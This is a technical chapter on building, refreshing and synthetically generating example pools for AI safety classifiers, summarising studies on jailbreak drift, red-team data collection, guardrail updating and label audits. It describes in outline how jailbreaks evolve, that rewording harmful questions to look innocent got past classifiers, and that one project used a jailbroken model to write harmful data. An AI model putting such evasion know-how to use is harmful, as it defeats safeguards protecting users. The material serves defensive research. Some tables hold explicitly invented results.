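A correctly labelled example may not help. Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, gave models 32 labelled sentences and asked whether new test sentences were positive or negative. They replaced some or all of the examples with edited versions, such as a positive sentence changed to begin "I can't say", and updated the labels to keep them correct. They left the test sentences unchanged.

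| Model | No examples | 32 original examples | 32 edited examples, correctly labelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 96.4% | 100.0% | 56.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98.2% | 98.9% | 66.0% |
| Gemma 4 2B | 100.0% | 99.8% | 83.2% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.9% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.4% |

The smaller models did much worse than with no examples, while the largest recent ones hardly changed. Distraction does not explain most of the drop, because Llama 2 7B still got 85.6% right when Qiu and colleagues replaced all the example sentences with neutral facts, such as "The sun rises in the east". They suggest that the edited examples led the model to treat meanings as reversed, even in ordinary sentences.

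These experiments did not involve safety, but something similar could happen with a safety classifier. Suppose a real chemistry teacher asks about chlorine, and the nearest entries in the pool are attacks by people pretending to be chemistry teachers. Every label is correct, yet the examples together suggest that mentioning a classroom makes a request unsafe.

The check is to try several selection rules on a development set with the same pool, number of examples and label balance. To find individual examples that make classification worse, Qiu and colleagues define the usefulness of example i as R(D without i) − R(D), where D is the set of examples in the prompt and R is the expected error rate. A negative value means that including the example raises the expected error rate. Measuring this for a fixed prompt of eight examples on 500 development texts takes nine runs per text, or 4,500 model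 calls.

### Examples can teach the source instead of the harm

A team might take its unsafe examples from a red-team exercise, in which people try to make a model misbehave, and its safe examples from customer-service logs. If the attacks are long and polished and the customers' questions are short and full of typos, a model can tell the two apart by style. If the test set was built the same way, this shortcut will raise the model's score.

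The Bluesky study has this kind of split, because only its safe examples came from verified organisations. Majumdar and colleagues did not test whether the models used the source as a cue, but their results show how the choice of safe test posts can hide false alarms. With prototypical examples, Gemma 4 flagged none of the 1,000 test posts from organisations, but it wrongly flagged about 5% of the harmless random posts. The examples may not be the cause, since Gemma 4 showed a similar but smaller gap when it had only the written policy. Posts from newsrooms and universities may be easy to recognise as harmless.

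Standard datasets can have the same problem. In the spam collection that Zhang and colleagues used, 425 of the 747 spam messages come from a British web forum, and 3,375 of the 4,827 legitimate ones come from a university in Singapore. A classifier could do quite well on it by recognising Singaporean English. Llama reached an F1 of 0.994 on the collection's own test messages when its examples came from the same collection. When its examples came from the three public datasets, its F1 for spam on the social network Mastodon was only 0.301. The low score is consistent with a reliance on source cues, but another likely reason is that spam on Mastodon often means posts full of links and hashtags, which look little like fraudulent text messages.

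Řeháček and colleagues provide more direct evidence, though their confounding factor was topic rather than source. For each scale they built a probe that scores a query by how far its embedding lies along one direction, which is the average difference between high-grade and low-grade queries. For the two urgency scales they usually compared queries on the same topic, but for topic sensitivity they had to compare 82% of the sensitive queries with the average of all the administrative ones. Topic then explained 81% of the variation in the sensitivity scores, compared with 12% for medical urgency and 22% for psychological urgency. Some link was inevitable because the sensitivity scale grades subject matter. But the probe mostly separated clinical questions from administrative ones, and its agreement with the oncologists' final labels was only 0.49.

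A test for source cues needs safe and unsafe texts from at least two sources, here called X and Y. The experimenter builds two pools of the same size. In the split pool, all the unsafe texts come from X and all the safe ones from Y. In the equalised pool, each source supplies half of the unsafe texts and half of the safe ones. The test set contains safe and unsafe texts from both sources. The table below uses invented results to show what a strong source cue would look like.

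| Examples in the prompt | Safe texts from X flagged | Safe texts from Y flagged | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 4% | 4 points |
| Split pool | 24% | 2% | 22 points |
| Equalised pool | 9% | 4% | 5 points |

The 4-point gap without examples shows that safe texts from X are somewhat harder to judge. The gap widens to 22 points with the split pool but stays near 4 with the equalised pool, so the source cue accounts for about 17 of the 22 points. Missed unsafe texts should show the opposite pattern, with the classifier missing more of those from Y when it is given the split pool.

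Majumdar and colleagues have already labelled some of the posts that an equalised pool would need. They collected 1,000 unmoderated posts that closely resembled moderated ones, and people judged about 65% of them harmless. Some of these harmless posts could replace the organisations' posts as safe examples, as long as they stay out of the test set. The organisations cannot serve as one of the two sources because they had almost no unsafe posts.

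When a source has only one label, pairs of edited texts offer another test. One edit changes whether the text is harmful but keeps its topic and style, while the other rephrases it without changing the harm. Řeháček and colleagues found that edits that changed the grade moved the medical-urgency score 3.7 times as far as paraphrases did, the psychological-urgency score 6.2 times as far, and the topic-sensitivity score only 1.9 times as far. When they retrained the probes on randomly shuffled grades, performance fell to chance, but this control cannot detect source cues because shuffling also breaks the link between source and label.

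### A pool can match the wrong target

A pool that matches a benchmark gives a reference score for that benchmark, but the score may not hold for the texts a classifier processes in use. Zhang and colleagues tested this on Mastodon. They drew 15,000 random English posts, used Llama to sort them into harmful and harmless, and took 1,500 from each group for people to label. They also labelled another 1,000 Mastodon posts to use as examples. Every prompt contained 48 randomly chosen examples.

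With examples from the public datasets, Llama's F1 was 0.887 on the datasets' own test texts and 0.795 on Mastodon. Zhang and colleagues expected examples from Mastodon to close this gap, but the Mastodon examples closed it on only one of the two tasks.

| Source of the examples | Precision, harmful or not | False positive rate, harmful or not | F1, harmful or not | Average F1, four categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
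| Public datasets | 0.724 | 20.3% | 0.795 | 0.712 |
| Mastodon | 0.714 | 22.4% | 0.770 | 0.779 |
| Mastodon, with a written reason for each label | 0.966 | 1.9% | 0.875 | 0.814 |

Matched examples made the model slightly worse at deciding whether a post was harmful, but better at choosing between toxic, spam, negative and benign, with the F1 for spam rising from 0.301 to 0.777. "Harmful" may have been too vague a label. It covered sad or frustrated posts as well as abuse, and when a separate round of labelling allowed several labels per post, about a third of the posts got more than one. A specific category gives the model more information about why an example has its label, and a written reason gives it even more.

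Zhang and colleagues gave DeepSeek-V3, another language model, the correct labels and had it write the reasons. They did not test reasons with the public examples, so matching may have contributed little to the increase to 0.875. A fair comparison would use reasons with both pools or with neither.

The test set also differs from ordinary Mastodon traffic. Llama had marked 2,384 of the 15,000 posts as harmful and 12,616 as harmless, so a post marked harmful was about five times as likely to enter the test set as one marked harmless. Llama labelled the posts using 48 random public examples, almost the same set-up as in the first row of the table. The test set therefore contains an unusually large share of that set-up's false positives, and the false positive rate of 20.3% is probably much higher than the rate on ordinary posts.

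To check whether a pool matches the right target, the experimenter needs a labelled random sample of recent texts from the source the classifier will be used on. Testing the classifier on this sample, first with examples from the benchmark-matched pool and then with examples from a pool drawn from the new source, shows how much of the benchmark score carries over.

### Why matching is still a sensible reference

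Most of these results don't show another pool beating a matched one under equal conditions. The Bluesky examples had different labellers from the test posts, and the entropy study compared ways of choosing examples from the same matched pools. In that study, average macro-F1 was about 0.57 with no examples and at least 0.67 with every selection rule. Part of this gain came from models learning the answer format. Caselli and Plaza-del-Arco counted unusable answers as "not toxic", and without examples one model gave unusable answers up to 84% of the time.

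The work by Qiu and colleagues even supports matching. Their edited examples did harm because they differed in form from the test sentences, and their analysis implies that the same examples can help when the test sentences share that form.

The clearest evidence against matching is the first Mastodon task, where the public examples beat the matched ones by 0.025. Both pools were tested with the same model, the same number of examples and random selection. But random selection doesn't use the close neighbours that a matched pool contains, and the two pools were labelled under different rules.

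A fair comparison needs pools of equal size and label balance, with the same labelling policy and the same choice of selection rules for each. Under those conditions, there is good reason to expect the matched human pool to do well, and its score is a useful reference for other pools.

The test set also has to be large enough to detect the differences that matter. With 89 real queries, Řeháček and colleagues could show only that their probes and the open models were equivalent to within 0.18 on the kappa scale. A test of that size could not distinguish a synthetic pool that matched the human one from a pool that fell 0.05 short.

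## Keeping human adversarial examples current

A pool of examples has to match the test set's period as well as its source. A pool from January and a test set from June can differ even if both came from the same chatbot and the same people labelled them. The gap is likely to be widest for adversarial sets, which contain texts written to make a classifier or model fail, because attackers drop methods that stop working and look for new ones.

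### Why an adversarial set ages

Jailbreaks are prompts meant to get round a chatbot's safety training, and the most popular ones kept changing during 2023. *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) tracked 76 reusable jailbreaks on a website where users voted for the ones that worked, estimating the daily votes from 188 archived snapshots of the site. The jailbreaks appeared at different times of the year, so a pool collected in March would have lacked some of the attacks in common use by November.

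Models and policies change too. If newer chatbots resist an attack that worked on older ones, a stored example of it may do little except make similar harmless requests look suspicious. A policy change can make a stored label wrong even though the text hasn't changed. *Zero-Shot Image Moderation in Google Ads* (2024) describes this problem in advertising, where classifiers that depend on human labelling often struggle to keep up with changes in both the ads and the rules.

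Publication also makes a set less useful as a test, because developers may train on it, knowingly or not. *GuardNet* (2026) reports that the open detector protectai-v2 had a perfect F1 of 1.000 on a benchmark that overlaps with public data. On 200 prompts published after the detector's release, its F1 was 0.000, meaning it caught none of the harmful ones. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) found that the guard model Qwen3Guard-8B judged 91.0% of public benchmark prompts correctly but only 33.8% of 145 new ones.

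Both results suggest leakage but don't prove it. Young's new prompts differed from the public ones in that many resembled professional requests, and a similar difference may explain part of the protectai-v2 result. A cleaner test would have new people write prompts under the same instructions as the original writers. Leakage can also distort a comparison of example pools. If the classifying model's training data included the test set, its no-example baseline will be too high, and every pool will seem to help less than it does.

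### What a fresh set costs

*Adversarial Nibbler* (Quaye, Parrish and colleagues, 2024) gives unusually detailed figures for collecting adversarial examples by hand. It describes a public competition to find harmless-looking prompts that make image generators produce unsafe pictures. The work is much the same as collecting adversarial examples for text classification.

Each participant typed a prompt, looked at up to 12 pictures from several models and chose an unsafe one. They then recorded their strategy, rewrote the prompt to describe the harm openly, and named the type of harm and any group it targeted. Five professional raters answered the same questions about each submission and judged whether the prompt itself looked safe. Participants earned points for each rater who found the prompt safe and the picture unsafe, with a multiplier for variety.

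The first round ran from July to October 2023, with six college hackathons to attract participants. 214 people tried 12,087 different prompts, and 88 of them submitted 1,518 prompt–picture pairs. These pairs contained about 1,240 different prompts, roughly a tenth of those tried.

Raters spent just over five minutes on each item, so five ratings for each of 1,518 pairs took about 630 hours. That is half an hour of professional time for each distinct prompt, not counting the participants' time or the work of running the competition. At an assumed wage of $20 an hour, the ratings alone would cost about $13,000. Quaye and colleagues consider it infeasible to collect data of this quality at 100 times the scale.

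In some categories, the raters' labels differed greatly from the participants'. Participants marked 407 pictures as showing stereotypes or bias, but three or more raters applied that label to only three pictures. For sexual content, the counts were much closer, at 821 and 769. Quaye and colleagues suggest that people's backgrounds shape what they see as a stereotype. A pool that kept only majority decisions would have had almost no examples of bias.

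One enthusiast supplied more than a third of the submissions, while the median participant who submitted anything contributed three. To keep that person's habits from dominating their analysis, Quaye and colleagues used random samples of 147 of the enthusiast's pairs. Later rounds brought more repetition. *From Seed to Harvest* (2025) reports 6,105 prompts after four rounds, of which 3,748 were distinct. The sexual category had eight times as many prompts as the hate category.

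Reusing a public collection saves less labour than it seems to. Piet and colleagues started with 2,674 distinct prompts marked as jailbreaks in JailbreakHub, a collection gathered from online forums and prompt-sharing sites. They removed 1,036 with keyword filters, checked the other 1,638 by hand and kept about 900. Some of the rejected prompts were harmful in other ways, but many were ordinary requests, notes to users or attacks that worked for only one purpose.

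### How quickly a fixed detector fell behind

Piet and colleagues' dataset has 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 benign queries, dated from February to December 2023. About 900 of the jailbreaks are the ones they checked by hand. The other 3,000 come from a simulation based on the voting site. For each day, they drew ten jailbreaks from the 76, some in proportion to their total votes and others in proportion to how fast their votes were rising. They gave nearly every jailbreak its own harmful request. The benign queries came from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations.

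After Llama 3.2 3B, a small open language model, was fine-tuned on the first month of data and then left unchanged, its false negative rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months. Over the whole period, it missed an average of about 4% of jailbreaks at a threshold that flagged 0.1% of benign queries.

They then retrained the detector every week in two ways. One version learned from the correct human labels for all the texts seen so far. For the other, people labelled only the first month of texts. After that, each week's detector labelled the new texts, and the next detector trained on those labels as if they were correct. Both versions missed only 0.3% of jailbreaks at the same 0.1% false positive rate.

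This success depended on the model and the starting data. The table gives the share of jailbreaks caught at a false positive rate of 1%.

| Detector and human-labelled starting data | Never retrained | Retrained weekly on human labels | Retrained weekly on its own labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B, one month | 98.0% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| Llama 3B, one week | 98.0% | 99.8% | 97.5% |
| TinyLlama, a model a third of the size, one month | 93.5% | 99.7% | 94.6% |
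| Llama 3B with only an added output layer trained, one month | 96.4% | 99.9% | 95.6% |

Human labels helped in every row, but the detector's own labels gave a clear gain only in the top one. That row averages ten runs, while the others report one run each, so differences of about a point may be noise. Retraining less often made the detector worse. With one week of starting data, a detector retrained every two months on its own labels did no better than one that was never retrained, at a false positive rate of 0.3%. Training only on the half of the new data that the detector was least certain about cut detection from 99.8% to 97.8% at a false positive rate of 1%.

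The speed of the drift comes partly from the simulation, in which Piet and colleagues treated each jailbreak from the site as new on the day its votes peaked. Each of these 76 jailbreaks appears about 39 times on average with different requests attached, so once the detector has learned one copy, the rest are fairly easy to detect. Almost all the jailbreaks came from websites and forums while the benign queries came from WildChat, so the detector could have used signs of the source to tell them apart. The repetition and the difference in sources may both make the error rates lower than they would be on real traffic.

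Piet and colleagues studied only reusable attacks that people wrote for a single message, and assumed that attackers did not know about the detector or adapt to it. They also assumed that the correct label for a text never changes, which rules out policy revisions. They retrained a model's weights, so their figures may not carry over to a pool whose examples affect only the prompt.

The weekly detector relied on attacks changing gradually. When Piet and colleagues tested it on two kinds of automatically generated attack that were absent from the data, it caught only 9% of one and 12% of the other. A separate monitor caught 40% and 59%. This monitor takes prompts that drew a harmful reply, separates the suspected jailbreak from the request, and tests the jailbreak with ten other requests that the model normally refuses. If the replies cover at least five types of harm, the monitor reports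 a jailbreak. It worked less well than the weekly detector on familiar attacks, so they propose using it to bring new ones to analysts' attention.

### Fresh texts or fresh labels

The two weekly versions used the same new texts and differed only in who labelled them. For the fully trained Llama model with a month of starting data, the new texts therefore produced the whole improvement, and new human labels added nothing measurable. This suggests that someone with a limited budget should spend more on finding current attacks than on relabelling every text.

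Self-labelling can't always replace human labels. TinyLlama's own labels recovered only about one of the six points that human labels gained. Self-labelling works when the classifier already gets nearly all the new texts right, which makes human labels redundant for those texts. It fails on attacks the classifier doesn't recognise, which are the cases a refresh most needs to fix.

The risk may be greater for a retrieval pool. If a classifier misses 90% of a new kind of attack and stores its own verdicts, the missed attacks enter the pool labelled "safe", and the retriever then supplies them as evidence whenever a similar attack arrives. Human reviewers should therefore concentrate on unfamiliar groups of texts and check a random sample of the rest.

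When a policy changes, as it did in the *CaseLaw* study, relabelling old texts under the new rule takes priority over collecting newer ones. Newer texts with outdated labels would not help.

Piet and colleagues show the value of fresh text but not of human authorship, because they did not compare human-written texts with machine-written ones. To separate these effects, an experimenter could test three retrieval pools of equal size on June data: human texts from January with human labels, human texts from June with the classifier's labels, and the same June texts with human labels. The experimenter should compare a synthetic pool written in June with the third pool, because comparing it with the January pool would mix up who wrote the examples with how recent they are.

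### Three systems that keep learning

Sangfor retrains its guardrail with a largely automatic pipeline, and the results show how much new examples can matter for unfamiliar threats. From April to June 2026, the guardrail faced 15 new threat scenarios, and the pipeline dealt with 14. The company's security team took over the other one, an attack in a language with little training data, after two failed attempts. Staff had previously managed three or four scenarios a month at most.

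Ming and colleagues describe six of the 15 in detail. Three were new ways of disguising familiar harmful requests, and three were kinds of content the guardrail had never learned to flag, namely false territorial claims, misinformation that could cause physical harm, and help with gambling. F1 on the six ranged from 0.25 to 0.87 just before the relevant update and was at least 0.96 on every one afterwards.

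The guardrail's F1 on gambling rose only from 0.52 to 0.60 over three updates aimed at other threats, then rose to 0.99 when it trained on gambling examples that the pipeline had generated from real ones. This is a good reason to add examples of new threats one kind at a time instead of relying on a large general pool.

The original guardrail both missed harmful requests and flagged harmless ones. It caught only 42.6% of harmful gambling requests. For one of the disguises, it caught 97.4% of harmful requests but also flagged 66.9% of harmless ones. An operator who looked only for missed attacks would not have noticed these false positives.

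Google has applied retrieval to the same problem in advertising. In *Google Ads Content Moderation with RAG*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2025) describe a language model that classifies ads using retrieved examples and additional reasoning. They report that it can enforce a rule against a new pattern of violation in "O(1) days", meaning a time that stays below a fixed limit, and that it is better than conventional classifiers at remembering known violations and generalising to others. Adding entries to an index can take only minutes or hours, so finding and checking examples probably takes up much of the remaining time.

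Routine moderation produces some fresh human labels without a separate collection effort. Google's *How automation is used in content moderation* explains that the company's AI removes some ads and sends more difficult cases to trained reviewers, whose decisions help build training data. But if reviewers mainly see ads that the AI has flagged, they may never see a new violation that it passes with confidence.

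*GuardrailAgent*, from November 2026, removes people from the updating process. It keeps separate knowledge bases of jailbreak prompts, summaries of research papers on attacks, and harmful replies. It searches for new papers and public datasets on a schedule the operator sets, and ranks the datasets by likes and downloads. In the main experiments, the knowledge bases held about 2,400 prompts, 30 summaries and 900 replies.

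It also stores any attack that its prompt check misses but its reply check catches. Starting from empty knowledge bases, this feedback alone raised average detection from 0.033 to 0.800. The gain was smaller for attacks whose wording varied most, because new ones resembled the stored prompts less.

However, the system can learn only from the misses it detects. In a test on prompts that had produced harmful replies, the reply check caught only 15.9% of the prompts that the prompt check had missed. At that rate, about five in six misses would never reach the knowledge base. The target models were also old and weakly protected, so these figures are weak evidence about current chatbots.

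Automatic filling also added poor examples. The system wrongly flagged 1.6% of 1,000 benign prompts, compared with 0.1% for the guard model Llama Guard 4. One false alarm was a request for a one-day itinerary in Rome, which matched a stored "jailbreak" that also asked for a travel itinerary. That entry came from the collection of forum prompts that Piet and colleagues had found unreliable. *GuardrailAgent* attributes such errors to matches with historical jailbreaks that no longer cause harm on modern models, but judging by this example, some entries may never have been attacks. A pool therefore needs a process for removing entries as well as adding them.

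### A refresh procedure

The procedure relies on the date and policy version stored with each entry. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) points out that no evaluation method can recover dates a dataset never recorded, and that a single snapshot cannot reveal drift.

Each month, a team can draw a new test slice from recent traffic, have people label it, and run the classifier on it before adding any of its texts to the pool. Popular attacks appear in many copies, so it helps to report one error rate for the whole slice and another for texts without a near-copy in the pool. The first measures performance on current traffic, and the second gives a better idea of how the classifier handles new material.

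The slice needs enough unsafe texts to show a change. With 200, a rise in the false negative rate from 0.2% to 5.5% would mean about 11 misses instead of none or one. With 20, it would mean about one miss instead of none, which could easily be chance. So the slice will usually need the same enrichment with suspicious texts as the original sample.

Missed cases should trigger extra refreshes between the monthly ones. Customers' complaints, audits of passed texts and harmful replies can reveal them. If the classifier normally misses 1% of unsafe texts, it should miss about two in a slice with 200. The chance of six or more misses is below 2%, so six would be a reasonable trigger. A similar limit for false positives would catch problems like the guardrail's excessive blocking at Sangfor.

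A search for unfamiliar texts can find problems before anyone complains. Ming and colleagues give each new conversation x a novelty score:

s(x) = (1/k) Σ (1 − cos(x, xᵢ))

The sum runs over the embeddings xᵢ of the k = 10 nearest training texts. The threshold is the 99th percentile of the scores the training texts get when compared with one another. About 1% of familiar traffic will therefore exceed it, so high-scoring conversations are grouped, and human reviewers see a group only when it has at least 30 members. The reviewers decide whether the group reflects a new harm, a harmless change in what people ask about, or noise. An example pool already has the embeddings this calculation needs.

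Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, offer a faster alarm for a stream of attacks. For each known attack method k, they measure how far a new prompt lies from that method's typical prompts and compare the distance with those of n stored prompts from the same method:

pₖ = (1 + number of stored prompts at least as far away) / (n + 1)

If 4 of 99 stored prompts are at least as far away as the new prompt, pₖ = 5/100 = 0.05. The evidence against method k is −ln pₖ, here about 3.0, while prompts that come from method k score about 1 on average. The detector averages this evidence over the last ten prompts for each known method and takes the lowest average. If this lowest average stays above a threshold for three steps in a row, the detector raises an alarm because the recent prompts don't match any known method. Taking the lowest average makes false alarms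 less likely when attackers switch between known methods.

This detector found 45.8% of unseen attack sources. A version that used the whole history found 64.8%, but old prompts could keep affecting it after attackers changed methods. Both versions need access to the internal representations of the model under attack, and a stream that, unlike ordinary traffic, consists of attacks. At these detection rates, an automatic alarm can supplement reports from people but cannot replace them.

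When a trigger leads to confirmed cases, maintainers should add some of them to the pool with correct labels and harmless counterparts, and keep the rest for testing. They should then consider retiring entries that have labels from an old policy, that often appear in the prompts behind false alarms, or that the retriever has not selected for several months. Entries with outdated labels may only need relabelling.

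Age alone is a poor reason to delete an example, because old attacks can return. Sangfor keeps the training data for every earlier threat, and its guardrail still had an F1 of 0.96 on the first threat after five further updates. Moving retired examples to an archive is safer, because they can be restored if the attack reappears. A rare category should keep a few examples even if the retriever seldom uses them.

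It also helps to keep one frozen slice that never enters the pool, along with a copy of the pool from the same date. Running the current and saved pools on both the current and frozen slices separates changes in the traffic from changes in the pool, as in these invented false negative rates.

| Pool | Frozen slice from January | New slice from June |
|---|---|---|
| January pool | 3% | 12% |
| June pool | 4% | 5% |

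With the January pool, the classifier misses nine percentage points more of the June texts than of the January ones, which shows how outdated the pool has become. Refreshing the pool reduces error by seven points on the June slice but adds one point on the frozen slice, perhaps because someone retired examples that were still useful. All four runs must use the same classifier and policy text, so if a provider has updated the model since January, the experimenter has to rerun the January pool instead of reusing its old score.

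The frozen slice should stay private, because publishing it would expose it to the same leakage as any other benchmark. After a major policy change, the slice needs new labels, and its old scores are not directly comparable with the new ones. Scoring the current classifier against both the old and new labels shows how much of the change in score comes from the policy.

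## Generating and checking a synthetic pool

Human examples of a rare or new kind of harm are slow to collect, so teams often have a language model write some. *Granite.Trust Policy Tools* (2026) describes two reasons why simply asking for unsafe texts tends to work badly. The model writes what its own safety training treats as unsafe, which may differ from the policy. Many of its texts are also harmless, and training a classifier on them makes it refuse harmless requests. In a retrieval pool, the harmless texts would carry the label "unsafe" and turn up whenever someone asked something similar.

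More careful methods differ mainly in what they start from, which may be a written policy alone, a policy with a few example texts, or a collection of real safe texts.

### Starting from a written policy

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic trained classifiers to block help with weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic began with a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules describing harmful and harmless content. In the chemical-weapons version, harmful content covers topics such as acquiring restricted chemicals, and harmless content includes explaining household chemicals and school chemistry.

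A "helpful-only" model, which has had no training to refuse harmful requests, writes queries for every category, then harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model removes any refusals. The pipeline then varies the texts by translating them, paraphrasing them and wrapping them in known jailbreaks. The helpful-only model also writes new attacks from descriptions of jailbreak techniques. Finally, the team adds harmless texts from outside contractors, so the data are not purely synthetic.

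With these classifiers, Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts that used techniques absent from the training data, compared with 14% without the classifiers. Software assembled those attempts, but people also tested an earlier prototype. In an estimated 3,000 hours or more of testing, nobody found a single method that got detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. One of the more successful tactics was to reword a harmful question to look innocent.

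The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. An improved version for the same weapons domain had a false positive rate of about 1.7%, and the chemical-weapons version raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points. Between versions, the team expanded the harmless rules, reset the thresholds and varied the texts in more ways, so the separate effect of each change is unknown, though Sharma and colleagues say that clearer harmless rules reduce false positives. False positives remained more common on chemistry questions, where safe and unsafe requests look most alike.

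Generating a synthetic pool mainly requires a detailed policy and a model that will write harmful text, and an outside team may not be able to get such a model. *SingGuard* (2026) solves this by using a jailbroken model for the harmful texts and a safety-trained one for the harmless texts. Because the two sets come from different models, a classifier could learn to recognise each model's style instead of the harm.

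### Adding a few example texts

*BARRED* (Mazza and Levi, 2026) generated training data from a task description and 10 to 30 unlabelled texts. For two of its four tasks, these starting texts were also machine-written.

GPT-5-mini writes and judges all the synthetic examples. It first lists the ways cases can vary, then many specific values for each. For a rule about customers who repeat themselves, one value is a message that swaps a word for its opposite. The program picks a value and a label at random, then prompts the model to write a borderline text that fits both and give a reason for the label.

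A debate then tests the label. An "advocate" always defends it, while two judges give verdicts over at most two rounds. The program accepts the text if both judges choose the intended label in the same round. Otherwise, the model revises the text in response to the judges' objections and the debate starts again. The program drops texts that keep failing.

In one example, a customer asks whether adding bets to a combined wager raises the payout, whether it lowers the payout, and whether removing bets lowers it. The intended label was that the customer had not repeated a message. The judges disagreed in the first round and swapped verdicts in the second. The revised text replaced one of the questions with one about cashing out early, which settled the label but also made the case easier. Debate may therefore remove some of the borderline cases that the method is meant to create.

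Mazza and Levi compared the debate with two alternatives by fine-tuning a classifier on each version of the data.

| How the pipeline checked its texts | Accuracy on human test data | Accuracy on synthetic test data |
|---|---|---|
| Debate and revision | 0.85 | 0.99 |
| No check | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| One model criticises and revises its own texts | 0.53 | 0.65 |

The two weaker versions were only slightly better than guessing on the human data. Self-criticism did not help, perhaps because a model working alone tends to repeat its first mistake. The version with no check also left out the revision step, so the debate may not account for all of the gain.

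Synthetic test data made the results look better than they were. In the main experiments, the best fine-tuned model scored 0.99 on synthetic questions about health advice and 0.89 on human ones, and two of the other three tasks showed the same pattern. A synthetic pool therefore needs a human test set, even if people have checked the synthetic one.

The fine-tuned model beat GPT-5-mini by 16 points on health advice but by no more than two on the other tasks. If the classifier is already as capable as the model that writes the examples, the examples may add little.

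The method saves human labour but uses many model calls. One task involved 1,350 debates, or roughly 4,000 to 7,000 calls, counting one to write each text and one per judge per round but excluding the advocate's calls. The judges are also copies of the model that wrote the texts, so they may share its misunderstandings of the policy.

### Rewriting real safe texts

Most applications have plenty of harmless traffic and few real violations. In *Fence*, Lakara, Shi and Silavong (2026) used safe queries from two financial applications at JPMorgan to generate unsafe ones. One application needed a guard against prompt injection (text that tries to override the application's instructions), and the other needed a guard against off-topic questions. *Fence* started with 500 safe queries for the first and 250 for the second, and generated an equal number of unsafe ones.

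Their method uses three models in a loop. The generator receives safe queries and a definition of the violation, and produces unsafe queries. The discriminator receives one real and one synthetic query, classifies which is which and outputs its reasons. The optimiser then rewrites the generator's prompt to encourage features that led the discriminator to misclassify synthetic queries as real, and to remove those that made them identifiable as synthetic. The loop ends after a set number of runs or when further changes bring little benefit.

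Lakara and colleagues trained the small model Gemma 3 1B on the output of the full loop, and again on the output of a single pass through the generator. The test sets contained only real queries labelled by people.

| Task | Unsafe queries in the test set | Macro-F1, single pass | Macro-F1, full loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-topic questions | 46 of 200 | 0.45 | 0.66 |
| Prompt injection | 114 of 581 | 0.86 | 0.92 |

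The loop helped on both tasks. On the off-topic test set, a classifier that called every query safe would have a macro-F1 of 0.44, so the model learned almost nothing from the single-pass data. Even with the full loop, accuracy was 76%, compared with 77% for calling every query safe. The size of the improvement is uncertain because the test set has only 46 unsafe queries.

Because every real query in this design was safe and every synthetic one was unsafe, the discriminator could tell them apart by harmfulness alone. When Lakara and colleagues let the optimiser rewrite the discriminator's prompt as well, it soon changed the prompt so that the discriminator looked for harmful content instead of unnatural language. They stopped this by keeping the prompt fixed. But in a retrieval pool built this way, signs of machine writing would still correlate with the label "unsafe", which is the split-pool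 problem again, with a model and a group of users as the two sources.

Ahmed, Qin and Huang (2026), in *Summarize, Judge, Refine*, applied a similar idea at Meta to advertisements whose landing pages don't match their promises. Realistic fake videos and web pages are hard to make, so one model first describes the advertisement and the page in text. Another model then writes four to six altered descriptions for each real, honest advertisement and labels them itself. Some introduce a deception, some only change the wording, and some contain small discrepancies that test the policy's boundary.

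The table shows F1 for each label on about 2,000 real advertisements with labels corrected by experts.

| Training data | F1, misleading | F1, not misleading |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.2% | 64.9% |
| Real honest advertisements and synthetic misleading ones | 93.6% | 78.2% |
| Real advertisements of both kinds, with synthetic variants | 93.7% | 79.3% |

The version with no real violations came close to the one with both kinds. The second column is more informative, because F1 for misleading advertisements was already above 92% before training. However, a larger model had supplied most of the labels in the full training set, so this is not a comparison with human-labelled data. That set also held about 66,000 advertisements labelled as honest, so the result doesn't show that a few hundred safe texts would be enough. It is also unclear whether the method would work for other policies, since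 Ahmed and colleagues tested only one.

Rewriting real queries suits categories that rarely appear in real data, which is why Řeháček and colleagues used it. The rewritten queries keep the subjects and vocabulary of real traffic. The method works less well for attacks that look nothing like an ordinary request, such as a page-long role-play jailbreak.

| Starting point | What a team needs | Main cost | Likely gaps |
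|---|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | Detailed rules and a model that will write harmful text | Writing the rules and generating on a large scale | Real users' wording, and harms the rules leave out |
| Policy and a few texts | 10–30 unlabelled texts | Several model calls to check each label | Subjects the model didn't list, and cases the judges dispute |
| Real safe texts | Hundreds of texts that someone has confirmed are safe | Access to private traffic and repeated generation | Attacks unlike ordinary requests |

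A team can combine these methods, for example by rewriting real queries for most categories and generating known jailbreaks from the policy. The starting texts must come from the data reserved for the pool, not from the test set. If a safe test text were rewritten into an unsafe example, the pool would contain a near-copy of it labelled "unsafe", and the retriever would probably select that copy when the test text is classified. *AdaGuard* (2026) similarly sets aside 20 whole categories for testing before any generation begins.

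### Checking the labels

Automatic checks can remove many bad labels. *SingGuard*, for example, keeps a text only if an independent second labelling matches the intended label. It checks again after translation, since translating a harmful request can weaken it. But a model can make the same mistake twice, so people should still audit a random sample of the texts that pass.

Lee, Shin and colleagues (2026) carried out such an audit in *Beyond Static Benchmarks*. They gave language models invented personas, each with a background, interests and a trolling strategy, and had them reply to real Reddit threads. Five people then judged 100 comments in context without knowing which were meant to be harmful. Half came from trolling personas and half from personas told to be helpful. On average, individual annotators matched the intended label 88.8% of the time, and the majority verdict matched it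 96% of the time. Agreement between annotators was 0.70 on Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters.

For a pool, the 96% estimates how often the labels are right. With four mismatches in 100, the true error rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 10%. Even if an audit of 100 texts found no errors, the true rate could be as high as 3%. The comparison was also fairly easy, because trolling usually looks different from a deliberately helpful comment. Labels on borderline texts are probably less reliable, so they deserve a separate, larger sample.

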